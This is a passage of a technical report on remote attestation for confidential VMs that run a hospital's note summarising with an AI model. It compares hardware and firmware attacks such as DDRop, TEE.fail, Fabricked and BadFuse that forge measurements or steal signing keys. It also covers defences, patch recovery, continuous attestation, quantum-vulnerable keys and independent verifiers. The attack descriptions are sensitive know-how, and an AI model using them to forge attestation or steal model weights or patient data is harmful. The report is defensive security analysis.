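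The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, doesn't protect a VM's measurement from the VM's owner. An attacker can start a VM with a back door and overwrite its launch measurement with that of the approved software. The record that holds the measurement is encrypted with the key of the attacker's own VM, so the integrity check passes and the firmware issues a valid report containing the false measurement. A verifier that requires cryptographic integrity can therefore still approve the backdoored VM.

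DDRop also interferes with protected VMs on AMD SEV-SNP, but the researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel TDX. They disclosed the findings to Intel and AMD before publication. Both companies had already treated interposer attacks as out of scope when they replied to TEE.fail.

### One genuine chip is enough

Robert Buhren of TU Berlin argued in 2021 that an attacker needs access to an EPYC processor, but not necessarily the one in the machine that the hospital rents. He and his colleagues had extracted AMD keys by briefly disturbing a chip's power supply. His argument, reported in TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, was a response to AMD's claim that the attack had little practical importance because it needed physical access to a server.

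A verifier that accepts any genuine, up-to-date chip will also accept one that an attacker bought second-hand. The attacker can spend months at home extracting the chip's key, then use it to answer challenges meant for a machine in a guarded data centre. DDRop gives an attacker a similar opportunity without key theft, as long as the manipulated server stays switched on.

An attacker with a false report still needs access to the secrets. To steal the weights, the attacker has to obtain the encrypted file and reach the key broker. An employee of the cloud operator could do both, then use the false report to get the decryption key from the broker. To steal the notes, the attacker has to get the hospital to connect to the rogue machine. A certificate from a recognised authority makes that harder, because the rogue machine would also need the private key for the service's domain name.

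The same weakness undermines GPU attestation, even though none of these attacks targets the GPU directly. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the confidential VM as its trust anchor.

Suppose an employee of the operator has a stolen Intel key. The employee starts a doctored program in an ordinary VM and uses the key to sign a quote that contains the approved measurement. The program then requests a report from a genuine GPU in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's service confirms it, so both proofs pass. The doctored program receives the notes and can copy them before they reach any GPU, or send them to an unprotected one.

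A false measurement has the same effect. The rogue program then runs in a real confidential VM, so it can open a normal session with the GPU and has the session keys. Repeating the GPU checks won't help, because the GPU's report contains no information about the software that sends it work. Composite attestation won't help either, because it accepts the processor's evidence as true.

### The dispute over physical access

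The manufacturers have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. Data centres have guards, cameras and locked racks. An interposer affects only the server that contains it, whereas a hypervisor flaw can expose every machine that runs the same software. Guaranteeing freshness for all of a server's memory would also reduce performance or capacity for every customer, including those who trust their operator's physical security.

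De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider", which has physical access to the servers. Installing their interposer requires brief, one-time access to the hardware, and the rest of the attack runs in software. They list three ways an attacker could get that access. A technician or contractor may already work at the racks. Someone in the supply chain could install the device, or swap in a modified memory module, before the server is delivered. A government or law enforcement agency could compel access.

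The manufacturers' case is strongest for attacks that read a victim's memory, because the attacker has to physically reach the server running the victim's workload. A hospital that has inspected its operator's procedures may reasonably accept the remaining risk from technicians. It has less reason to accept the risk of compelled access, since physical security doesn't protect against a lawful order requiring the operator to provide access.

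Guarding data centers doesn't prevent false measurements or stolen keys if the verifier accepts any genuine chip, because attackers can use their own servers in buildings they control. Excluding physical attacks from the threat model would make sense only if verifiers also checked that the chip was in a protected place, but the manufacturers' standard evidence doesn't show where a chip is.

Software and physical attacks are also harder to separate than the exclusion implies. Shen and Qin note that some attacks on the memory system can sometimes be done through software alone. Fabricked and Mior need a modified BIOS, which some motherboards block, but an operator that commissions its own motherboards can avoid that restriction.

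### Which defences help

Firmware updates work well against firmware flaws if the verifier raises its minimum version. A host that uses Fabricked can falsify a measurement, but it doesn't gain the signing key of a newer firmware version, so it can't pass as updated. The evidence can also confirm fixes elsewhere in the processor. For example, AMD lets a guest check in its attestation report that the machine has the fix for a flaw, found by Google researchers, that could let an attacker load malicious microcode.

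Fixes can arrive late. When the Mior researchers published, AMD had not yet given the complete platform firmware to server makers, who supply customers with BIOS updates. An operator may be able to load the August SEV firmware separately, since AMD supports such updates on a running system. The hospital should ask which fixes the operator has installed and how its verifier can recognise them.

Some fixes involve changing settings. StackWarp, an attack published in January 2026, lets a malicious host corrupt data or redirect a program inside a running AMD VM. Ruiyi Zhang, one of its discoverers, told The Hacker News (2026) that operators should install the updates and consider temporarily disabling hyperthreading for VMs that need particularly high integrity. Hyperthreading lets one processor core run two tasks at once.

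Updates can't add freshness to hardware that was built without it or recall a stolen root seed.

Start-up checks catch BadRAM's altered capacity record but miss Battering RAM, which stays inactive until the checks are over. TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which an attentive operator might notice. DDRop is a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. A start-up check also depends on someone who wants to find the device, so the hospital can't count on the operator's inspection if the operator's own technician fitted it.

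Limiting which machines the verifier accepts is the most useful step the hospital and the model company can take themselves. They can ask the operator for the chip IDs of the servers assigned to them and have the verifier reject all others. A key stolen from a second-hand chip then fails, because its certificate belongs to a chip that isn't on the list. An attacker would have to get past the data centre's physical security to reach one of the listed servers.

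The provider has to update such a list whenever it replaces a server, and it may hide its AMD chip IDs altogether. A VLEK certificate can still exclude an outsider's hardware, but the provider's machines appear to share the key, so stealing it from one machine could compromise the whole fleet.

The relying party can also require evidence from a second manufacturer, as Apple does for its servers at Google, so that a stolen Intel key alone isn't enough to forge the proof. But the second root of trust must attest to the same machine and its software. A GPU report doesn't do that, so an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU together don't provide two independent proofs about the program in the VM.

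Proofs of location are meant to show that a machine is where the operator says it is. One method measures how fast the machine replies. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the request can't have come from more than 150 km away. An attacker can make a machine seem farther away, but not closer, by delaying the reply. The 44 km precision that Alpay and Alpay achieved with one GPU could help confirm a region but not a particular building.

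The timed answer also has to come from the chip that signs the evidence. Otherwise, an attacker who has copied the signing key could use a computer near the right data centre to answer quickly and sign correctly. The proof of ownership in *TEE Anchor* would exclude a server in someone's garage, but the hospital would again have to trust the owner's guards and staff. Neither method helps against an insider or a government order, because the machine is then where it should be.

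The hospital can combine these measures by requiring current firmware, a list of chips and a named data centre. The model company should also have its broker release the key only for a planned deployment and alert someone to any other request.

### The attacks compared

| Attack | Access needed | Assumption that fails | Tested hardware | Result | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
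| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | The security processor's writes reach memory | AMD EPYC 9135 | False measurement; access to a victim's memory | Fixes released 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | The security processor reads back real memory | AMD EPYC 9135 | False measurement; access to a victim's memory | SEV firmware 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
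| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | The cache keeps no readable trace of a VM | AMD EPYC | Leak of a victim's data; the report stays true | Microcode 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | Host software and firmware storage | The root seed stays secret | AMD EPYC 7413 | Stolen keys for every firmware version | Security brief on the first stage, MilanLaunchy |
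| BadRAM, 2024 | Memory module's capacity record | Each address has its own memory cell | AMD SEV-SNP | False measurement | Some mitigations |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 interposer | Addresses that pass the start-up check stay separate | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Access to SGX memory; false attestation on AMD | AMD excludes physical attacks of this type |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 interposer | Encrypted traffic reveals nothing | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | Stolen certification key on Intel; data leak on AMD | Out of scope for both; AMD plans no fix |
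| DDRop, September 2026 | Host software and a brief visit to fit a DDR5 interposer | Memory holds the latest data | Intel TDX, Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | On TDX, false measurement in both modes and access to a victim's memory in the default mode | Both had already excluded interposers |

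## Keeping the proof valid over time

AMD's fixes for Fabricked and Skyfall protect the hospital only after the operator installs them, and the hospital can't rely on the operator having done so until its verifier requires the new versions.

### How a valid proof goes out of date

A confidential VM may run for months after the hospital approves it. During that time an intruder can exploit a bug in the server program, researchers can publish a firmware flaw, or the manufacturer can revoke a certificate. The operator can also restart the VM or move it to a host with older firmware.

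Requesting new evidence helps the verifier find problems with firmware and certificates, because it can check them against current ratings and revocation lists. New evidence does little to detect an intruder who breaks in after launch, because the break-in doesn't change the launch measurement.

A client may also rely on outdated evidence when it resumes a TLS session, because resumption skips the full handshake and the client still depends on the evidence from the original session. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) suggest turning resumption off, limiting it to the interval between attestations, or checking the machine's status before sending data.

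### Recovery after a firmware flaw

Intel calls its repair process a TCB recovery and gives each one a number.

1. Intel fixes the faulty component and usually raises its security version number. For microcode, the processor then refuses to load a lower version.
2. The operator installs the fix.
3. The host gets a new certificate for its signing key. Intel's service returns the one that matches the host's patch level.
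4. Intel publishes a new rating table. Hosts without the fix drop from "UpToDate" to "OutOfDate", although nothing on them has changed.
5. The hospital and the model company tighten their policies.

The work in step 2 varies. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, recovery 20 required a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer. Recovery 21, which fixes flaws in the TDX module, requires only a new module. Some hypervisors can load it while VMs are running, but other hosts have to restart.

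A module loaded this way disappears when the host restarts, as Gao (2026) explains in *x86/virt/tdx*, documentation for the Linux kernel. The host then goes back to the copy in its BIOS, which may be the vulnerable one. Gao also describes two version fields in the quote. TEE_TCB_SVN records the module version at the VM's launch, and TEE_TCB_SVN_2 records the current version. The hospital should check both. If the old module had a flaw that could falsify measurements, updating it doesn't make the VM's launch measurement trustworthy, so the hospital needs a new VM.

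Step 4 happens twice, because Intel's default "standard" ratings lag a year behind the "early" ones. Recovery 21 entered the early ratings on 10 February 2026 and will enter the standard ratings on 10 February 2027. A verifier can also request the ratings for a particular recovery number, which helps when a second recovery begins before the first has reached the standard ratings. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, describes this option.

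The ratings can be wrong. In May 2025, Intel's early data required a BIOS update for some hosts that should have needed only a microcode update, as Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. Intel's verification library could also omit security advisories from its results until version 1.24 fixed the problem in late 2025. A hospital that grants exceptions for individual advisories needs version 1.24 or later.

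AMD and NVIDIA customers have to do more of step 5 themselves. They take the minimum version from the manufacturer's security bulletin and enter it in the verifier's policy.

### A fleet with 30 unpatched hosts

Intel's *Platform TCB* includes a sample policy for customers who need some leeway after a flaw is disclosed. The policy accepts an outdated host for seven months, counted from the date of the host's existing patch level rather than from the disclosure. According to a comment in the sample code, a host must be both up to date and within that period, but the code accepts a host that meets either condition.

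Suppose a national hospital group runs its summaries on 200 Intel hosts and uses this policy with early ratings. All figures here are invented.

| Date | Event | Patched | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Date of the patch level that all the hosts have reached | 200 | 0 |
| 1 March | Intel discloses a new flaw and releases the fix | 0 | 200 |
| 15 March | The operator has tested the fix and begun installing it | 90 | 110 |
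| 1 April | Cut-off, seven months after 1 September | 170 | 30 |
| 22 April | A delayed BIOS arrives for the last 30 hosts | 200 | 0 |
| 1 March, a year later | Intel's standard ratings include the flaw | 200 | 0 |

The operator had only 31 days between the disclosure and the cut-off. At the busiest hour, the group needs 180 hosts.

| Choice on 1 April | Hosts available at the peak | Effect on service | Notes processed on unpatched hosts |
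|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all 30 | 170 | 5.6% of peak requests have to wait | None |
| Accept all 30 until 22 April | 200 | None | 15% |
| Accept 10, at peak hours only | 180 | None | 5.6% at the peak, none otherwise |

The last two rows assume that requests are spread evenly. A dishonest operator could deliberately leave one host unpatched and send it far more than its share of requests, so the hospital's own software should decide which host gets each request. The choice also depends on the advisory, because the hospital can tolerate a flaw that only crashes machines, but not one that lets the host falsify measurements.

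The model company has less reason to compromise, because a single vulnerable host can leak the whole model. Its key broker can refuse new requests from the 30 hosts, but VMs that started before the cut-off already have the weights in memory and will keep them until someone shuts the VMs down. The company could build a time limit into the VM's measured software to avoid relying on the operator for this.

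Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) describes one such decision. Flashbots, which builds blockchain software, fixed two TDX flaws on its affected systems before Intel disclosed them, except on the hosts of its BuilderNet service. It fixed those shortly after the disclosure, and justified the delay on the grounds that they had no untrusted privileged users. The hospital can't make that argument because it doesn't want to trust the operator's administrators, who are privileged users.

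### When to attest again

| Method | Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intervals | A timer, for example every hour | New ratings, revoked certificates, machines that stop answering | Break-ins that leave the measurements unchanged |
| On events | A restart, a move, a software release, a new advisory or an alarm | Known changes, without waiting for the timer | Changes that nobody reports |
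| Continuously | A short timer, with measurements of the running software | Some break-ins, often within minutes | Attacks that stay within permitted behaviour |

The hospital shouldn't rely on the operator to report restarts. A VM loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, including the key to the weights, so it has to pass attestation again to get the key back. This works only if the software never writes the key to disk.

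Checking 200 hosts every hour takes 4,800 attestations a day, and checking them every minute takes 288,000. If each host has eight GPUs, checking every minute also produces 2.3 million GPU reports a day. Short intervals are worth this load mainly if the evidence includes something that changes while the software runs.

### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

Spina and colleagues set out to supply such evidence. Their framework is a public review draft from May 2026, written by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary.

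The framework has six components. The target machine runs the workload. One gatherer collects measurements from it, and another fetches the expected values. An appraiser compares the two, and a publisher signs and sends the result. The customer's validator then acts on it, for example by cutting off access to keys. The appraiser runs inside the protected environment or next to it, because checking the kernel may cover gigabytes of memory that the customer would not want to send elsewhere.

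The evidence has three layers: the platform, the software image and the running software. By default, the gatherer collects evidence about the running software every 60 seconds. For the kernel, this includes hashes of the tables that direct system calls and interrupts, a list of loaded modules and, with specialised tools, a deeper check of memory structures. For applications, it includes newly loaded programs, new processes, outgoing connections and patterns of system calls. If an intruder made the hospital's server program open a command shell or connect to an unknown address, the appraiser could detect it.

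A validator can also request an immediate check. If a machine sends nothing for two intervals, the publisher reports a failure. A restarted machine must begin again with no inherited trust. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine instead of repairing it.

The framework assumes that the hardware is sound and excludes physical attacks such as DDRop. Unknown side channels remain a risk. The framework also can't detect attacks that change only data, such as by changing a flag that marks a user as an administrator. The basic kernel checks miss some hooks that redirect functions without altering the tables, and Python code loaded while the program runs may escape measurement.

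The draft allows the appraiser to run as a helper container in the same VM as the workload, but an intruder who controls that VM's kernel could then feed it false readings. Running it at a more privileged level, which SEV-SNP supports, avoids this. The draft has no performance measurements, and its reference implementation is still to come. Even a fast response comes too late to protect notes or weights that an intruder copied in the first minute.

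### WarpGuard and the GPU

MITRE's draft leaves behavioural evidence from inside the GPU to future work with manufacturers. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that collects some of this evidence through control-flow attestation, which checks the order in which a program's instructions run. An attacker who overwrites a return address can make unmodified code run in an order its programmers never intended, without changing the code's hash.

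WarpGuard uses a map of permitted jumps, made beforehand from a trusted copy of the program. Added code logs the path the program takes as it runs, and a verifier compares the log with the map. Logging each of a GPU's thousands of threads would be too slow, so WarpGuard writes one record for each warp, a group of 32 threads on NVIDIA GPUs that normally execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard also records which CPU instruction launched each GPU program and with what settings. This is meant to expose an attacker who substitutes one approved GPU program for another.

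The researchers tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots. They reproduced a published attack that overflows a buffer on the GPU, and the verifier detected the forbidden jump. They argued that WarpGuard would also detect substituted programs but did not test this.

| Workload | Slowdown when logging each function | Slowdown when logging each block of instructions |
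|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models | 1.9 to 6.9 times | 15.5 to 120 times |
| SPECaccel scientific benchmarks | 1.2 to 113 times, mean 26.7 | 2.4 to 128 times, mean 39.3 |

Even in the best AI result, the overhead would nearly double the number of GPUs needed, though Lindenmeier and colleagues call it moderate. Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code. The researchers know of no public hardware tracing for NVIDIA GPUs that could replace these tools.

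The WarpGuard prototype collects records from the processor but doesn't verify them, and a person has to check the launch records by hand. It can't handle GPU code that frameworks such as PyTorch generate while running. A compromised GPU program might also alter the log before the processor reads it. The prototype identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast hash not designed to resist deliberate collisions. WarpGuard also trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, so in a confidential VM it would still depend on the processor's evidence. For now, the hospital can follow this research without making it a product requirement.

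### Signing keys and quantum computers

Firmware updates can't easily replace a signature scheme that is built into the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves, and AMD's root and intermediate keys use RSA. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in both schemes. The hashes used for measurements are much less vulnerable to quantum attacks.

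| Private key that the attacker calculates | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One chip's signing key | Forge reports from that chip |
| The manufacturer's root key | Certify chips that don't exist, or a false key for a chip on the hospital's list |
| A firmware-signing key | Make genuine chips accept firmware with a back door |
| A temporary key from a recorded connection | Read the notes or the model key sent over it |

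An attacker can't forge anything until they have a quantum computer, but they can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once they do. Patient notes stay sensitive for decades, so the hospital should replace the key exchange in its connections first. Spina and colleagues recommend ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant standard, and point out that TLS can already combine it with an older key exchange method. The model company needs the same protection when its broker sends out the key that decrypts the weights.

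Spina and colleagues call the manufacturers' report signatures "hardware-locked" because customers can't change them. The term may be too strong for Intel, whose Quoting Enclave is software that Intel could in principle update to use another signature scheme. But the certificates above it and the keys that the chip uses to check its firmware would also have to change, and Intel acknowledges that nobody can change the key fuses after manufacture. Spina and colleagues leave the timelines for replacing the signatures to a later companion document.

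On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration to post-quantum cryptography. It warned that the algorithms in hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). It told operators to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust, and to plan for replacing hardware, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports.

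That day, the NSA and two other US agencies confirmed in a joint statement that AI companies had found weaknesses affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

The published deadlines are for users of cryptography, not for chip makers' attestation keys:

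- New US national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older ones that can't run them will be phased out by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.
- A presidential order of June 2026 requires US agencies to move certain uses of their high-value systems by 2030 or 2031, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).
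- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urges large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports.

These dates may become earlier. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST announced that it was working on a faster timetable for retiring vulnerable algorithms, according to Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026).

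Anthropic's November research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA, gives little reason to delay migrating to post-quantum cryptography. Experts quoted in the Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* considered a practical attack far off and advised organisations to continue migrating. The NSA's suite, as listed in Stern's slides (2026), uses ML-DSA for general signatures but LMS or XMSS for firmware. LMS and XMSS rely on hash functions, so a weakness in lattices would not affect them. A hospital buying new servers can ask which algorithms the chip uses to check firmware and sign reports, and which of them an update can replace.

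### Signals to watch

Some signals appear in the attestation results. Intel adds the code INTEL-DOC-10000 after a processor's normal servicing period ends, when further updates may require a fee. After INTEL-DOC-10001 appears, Intel gives the processor no positive rating. A verifier that uses the standard ratings may receive both codes later. Other signals concern the verifier. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in its quote verification library that could leave customers with too little detail to judge a platform.

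| Signal | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| A new Intel recovery, or a bulletin from AMD or NVIDIA | Install the fix, raise the minimum version and set an end date for exceptions |
| A host becomes "OutOfDate" | Read its advisories, then refuse it or accept it until a fixed date |
| A manufacturer revokes a certificate | Refuse the host and replace the keys it has received |
| A VM restarts or moves | Attest it again from the beginning |
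| A VM misses reports for two intervals | Treat it as failed and start a replacement |
| An unknown process or outgoing connection | Withhold further keys, save the records and replace the VM |
| A flaw in the verifier's software | Update the verifier and repeat recent checks |
| INTEL-DOC-10000 | Pay for extended servicing or order replacements |
| INTEL-DOC-10001 | Take the host out of service |
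| A manufacturer introduces quantum-resistant signatures | Find out which chips support them, add the new root key and set a date for refusing the old one |

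## Choosing who does the checking

Running a verifier means following the bulletins, rating tables and revocation lists of several manufacturers, and a hospital may prefer to leave that to someone else. It can use the cloud operator's verifier, the chip maker's, or one run by an outside company. Each returns a signed token, which the hospital's software accepts in place of the evidence. If whoever runs the verifier lies or makes a mistake, the hospital can send its notes to a machine that should have failed the check.

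Who chooses the verifier depends on where the VM sends its evidence. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes two models from the RATS architecture. In the passport model, the VM gets a token from a verifier and shows it to the relying party, so the VM and the relying party must agree on a verifier beforehand. In the background-check model, the VM sends its evidence to the relying party, which chooses the verifier. This model suits the hospital better, because the hospital holds the original evidence and can ask another verifier to check it.

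### Four kinds of verifier

A hospital that wants its own verifier can start from open-source programs such as Trustee and Veraison, which need a separate plugin for each kind of evidence. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that Trustee treats Intel's and AMD's evidence as two platforms on ordinary servers and as two more on Azure, which wraps the evidence in vTPM records. The plugins read data that an attacker may have crafted, and a bug in one plugin can compromise the results for every platform.

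In TrustMee, the evidence identifies a small program that can check it, and the verifier runs this program in a sandbox. A malicious program could still report any evidence as valid, so the verifier includes the program's hash in the result, and the relying party has to reject results with hashes it doesn't recognize.

Even if the hospital runs the verifier, it still depends on the operator for reference values. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, verification without blind trust in the provider requires open formats and preferably open-source components. *SoK* found in early 2025 that none of the confidential VMs it studied at Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers verify the whole trusted computing base. Amazon published the source of its virtual firmware but modified customers' VM images with a closed tool before launch. On Azure's AMD machines, Microsoft's software requested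 the hardware report once at start-up and stored it, so customers could not include a fresh nonce in it.

Using the cloud operator's verifier takes the least work. For Google Cloud Attestation, Google obtains endorsements from the hardware makers but maintains the reference values and policies and signs the tokens itself.

Microsoft Azure Attestation gives customers more control. They write the policy, and Microsoft runs the critical steps in an SGX enclave to keep its own staff out of them. A customer can check the enclave's quote, which is embedded in the certificate for the token-signing key. But to confirm that it is the right enclave, the customer has to ask Azure support for the expected value of the MRSIGNER field, which identifies the key that signed the enclave's code. Any program that Microsoft signed with that key would match. The certificate also contains a hash of the code, but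 *SoK* notes that outsiders can't reproduce it because the source is closed. The enclave therefore protects customers from a rogue administrator who lacks the signing key, but not from Microsoft as a company.

With Intel Trust Authority, the customer writes the policy and Intel signs the token. Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025) describes two ways to obtain reference values for the virtual firmware: the customer can import Google's published values or record values from a VM that it believes to be good. Recording shows only that later VMs match the first one. If the operator had tampered with the first VM, the customer would go on approving VMs with the same changes.

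By default, Intel's service signs a token even when the evidence fails the customer's policy, and lists the failed policy in the token. Software that checks only the signature would accept that token. According to Intel's release notes (2025), customers can set the PolicyMustMatch option to withhold the token instead.

Intel lets customers audit its verifier for up to two years after it issues a token. Intel's *Faithful Verification tool* (2024) retrieves the quotes of the enclaves that produced the token and compares them with a list of permitted measurements. Because Intel supplies that list and certifies the keys behind the quotes, the audit can reveal tampering with the service but not dishonesty by Intel itself.

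NVIDIA's service is the most self-contained, because NVIDIA also generates the reference values when it builds its driver and VBIOS. The hospital already trusts Intel and NVIDIA to make their chips honestly, so using their verifiers doesn't require it to trust another company. But the hospital must also trust an online service that can have bugs, as CENSUS found with Intel's.

DigiCert, a US company best known for issuing website certificates, offers the fourth kind.

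| Verifier | Supplies reference values | Sets policy | Signs result | Could lie undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own | Chip makers, operator and model company | Hospital | Hospital | Any supplier whose values the hospital can't reproduce |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Azure Attestation | Customer's policy; Microsoft for its own firmware | Customer | Microsoft | Microsoft |
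| Intel Trust Authority | Customer or Google | Customer; a built-in policy for Google's Confidential Space | Intel | Intel; Google about its own firmware |
| NVIDIA's service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA; the customer decides which results to accept | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| DigiCert's service | Not public | Not public | DigiCert | DigiCert and whoever supplies its values |

The manufacturer of the processor could also lie in every row, since it certifies the keys that sign the evidence.

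### Google's first offer of independence

In 2025, Google began offering Intel Trust Authority as a free alternative to its own verifier for VMs with Intel TDX on its C3 machines. *Innovate with Confidential Computing* (Kolga and Lo, 2025), a July post, presented this as "operator-independent attestation" for customers in regulated industries who want the infrastructure and its verifier to come from different companies. C3 machines have no GPUs, so the offer as announced did not fit the hospital's model.

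The offer also covered Confidential Space, a Google service in which several parties let an agreed program work on their data. When customers use Intel's verifier there, Google no longer signs the result, but it still supplies the reference values that system images are checked against. Intel keeps these values in a policy that customers can't see. *Intel Tiber Trust Authority Integrates with Google Cloud Confidential Space*, a post by Yu, Yeluri and colleagues from both companies, confirms that Intel enforces Google's values by default. Intel (2025) therefore goes too far in saying that using its verifier "removes Google from the trust boundary".

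Google's virtual firmware is especially important because, on Google's TDX machines, it records the first measurements in the runtime registers. Doctored firmware could record the approved kernel's measurement but start a different kernel. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes some ways for customers to check the firmware. Google signs a "launch endorsement" with the expected measurements of each release, and customers can download the matching binary and hash it themselves. An expert could then examine the binary. If Google endorsed a doctored release, a customer who had saved the endorsement could use Google's signature to prove it.

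### What DigiCert announced

On 23 June 2026, DigiCert (2026) announced a service with Google Cloud after a year of joint work. DigiCert called itself a "neutral third-party root of trust" and promised that the service would independently verify workloads and infrastructure using cryptography, give stronger assurance that nobody has tampered with them, and provide a common root of trust across cloud environments.

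DigiCert did not specify what it signs, whose reference values it uses or which processors and GPUs the service covers. It also gave no information about audits, availability or what happens after a mistake. No technical specification for the Google service is public.

According to DigiCert's white paper *The New Trust Architecture for AI* (April 2026), software in the VM collects evidence from Intel TDX and sends it to DigiCert's attestation service, which checks the certificate chain, compares the measurements with "firmware endorsements" and returns a signed token. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a set of slides by DigiCert executive Trzupek, shows similar steps and adds a certificate and an entry in a public log.

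DigiCert probably compares Google's firmware, at least in part, with values that Google supplies. DigiCert doesn't say who issues the firmware endorsements, but Google uses almost the same term for its own signed values. The white paper also names go-tpm-tools, which Google lists among its tools, as the program that collects the evidence.

The value of the service depends on what DigiCert signs.

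| If DigiCert signs | The hospital learns that | It still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal results | DigiCert checked this machine's evidence | The chip's key and the source of the reference values |
| Reference values | DigiCert stands behind a list of approved software | That DigiCert examined the software and didn't just copy the list |
| Host firmware | The firmware is a release that DigiCert approved | That the host runs this release |
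| Certificates | A key belongs to a particular machine or company | That the approved software still holds the key |

The white paper points to appraisal results. Trzupek's demonstration also issues a certificate that contains measurements of the VM and is valid for 90 days. If Intel disclosed a new flaw the day after DigiCert issued the certificate, the certificate would still look valid for almost three months.

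DigiCert's service has an advantage over Intel's because DigiCert makes neither the chips nor the cloud. But DigiCert says it operates the service "for major cloud providers". If Google pays for it, DigiCert has a commercial reason not to embarrass Google. Website certificates have the same conflict of interest, since the website's owner pays the certificate authority.

### Three failures

Suppose the hospital's operator uses Intel TDX, and an outside company checks the evidence and signs a second token.

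A dishonest operator could run the summarising program in an ordinary VM and have its own verifier approve it. The operator's token alone wouldn't reveal this, but the outside company would catch it because the operator can't produce a genuine quote for an unprotected VM.

A cleverer operator would tamper with the virtual firmware and add the altered version's hash to the reference values. The chip would correctly sign that hash, the outside company would find it on the operator's list, and the machine would pass. The second signature would make the deception more convincing. To detect the tampering, the outside company would have to build the firmware from source or examine the binary itself.

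Ten signers would protect against a stolen chip key no better than one. All verifiers check the quote against the same manufacturer's root, so they would all accept a quote forged with that key.

In this case the operator may be more useful than the outside company, because it knows which chips it owns. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure the verifier that a workload runs in a trusted facility on uncompromised hardware. The design assumes that the provider's physical infrastructure is trustworthy but that its software may be hostile. The hospital would again depend on the operator for one fact, the machine's location.

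The outside company may also be careless and forget to check the debug bits in the quote. The operator could then switch on debugging, start the approved software, get a valid token from the outside company, and read the notes from memory. Requiring the operator's token as well would not help, because the operator can make its own verifier approve the machine.

| Failure | Operator's verifier | Outside company | What would catch it |
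|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves an unprotected VM | Passes it | Refuses it | Any outside check of the quote |
| Operator endorses doctored firmware | Passes it | Passes it if it uses the operator's values | Reference values from independently examined code |
| Thief uses a stolen chip key | Passes it, unless it checks the chip against its inventory | Passes it | A list of permitted chips |
| Outside company skips the debug check | Passes it if the operator is dishonest | Passes it | The hospital's own check of the debug bits |

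The hospital can avoid much of this risk by keeping the original quote and checking the signature, nonce, debug bits and measurements itself. An outside verifier can still do the tedious work of tracking advisories and firmware ratings.

If the hospital does use two verifiers, it should require both to approve. Accepting either one would let an attacker choose the weaker. Requiring both makes outages more frequent, however. If each service is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are available

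0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8% of the time.

That doubles the expected downtime from about 9 to 17.5 hours a year. During that time, running machines could continue until their next attestation, but new ones could not start. Some dependencies are also easy to miss. According to Intel, NVIDIA does not guarantee availability for GPU checks unless the customer supplies an access key for its service.

### What made website authorities accountable

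Browsers have relied on outside signers for decades, and some of those signers have failed badly. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

Public logs of certificates followed, and Chrome now rejects a publicly trusted certificate unless it comes with proof that it was logged. The logs work because a domain's owner can recognise a certificate it never ordered. Certificate authorities also have to follow rules from the CA/Browser Forum, a body of authorities and browser makers, and pass regular audits of their compliance. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the forum has voted to reduce certificate lifetimes to 47 days, which limits how long a mistake can last.

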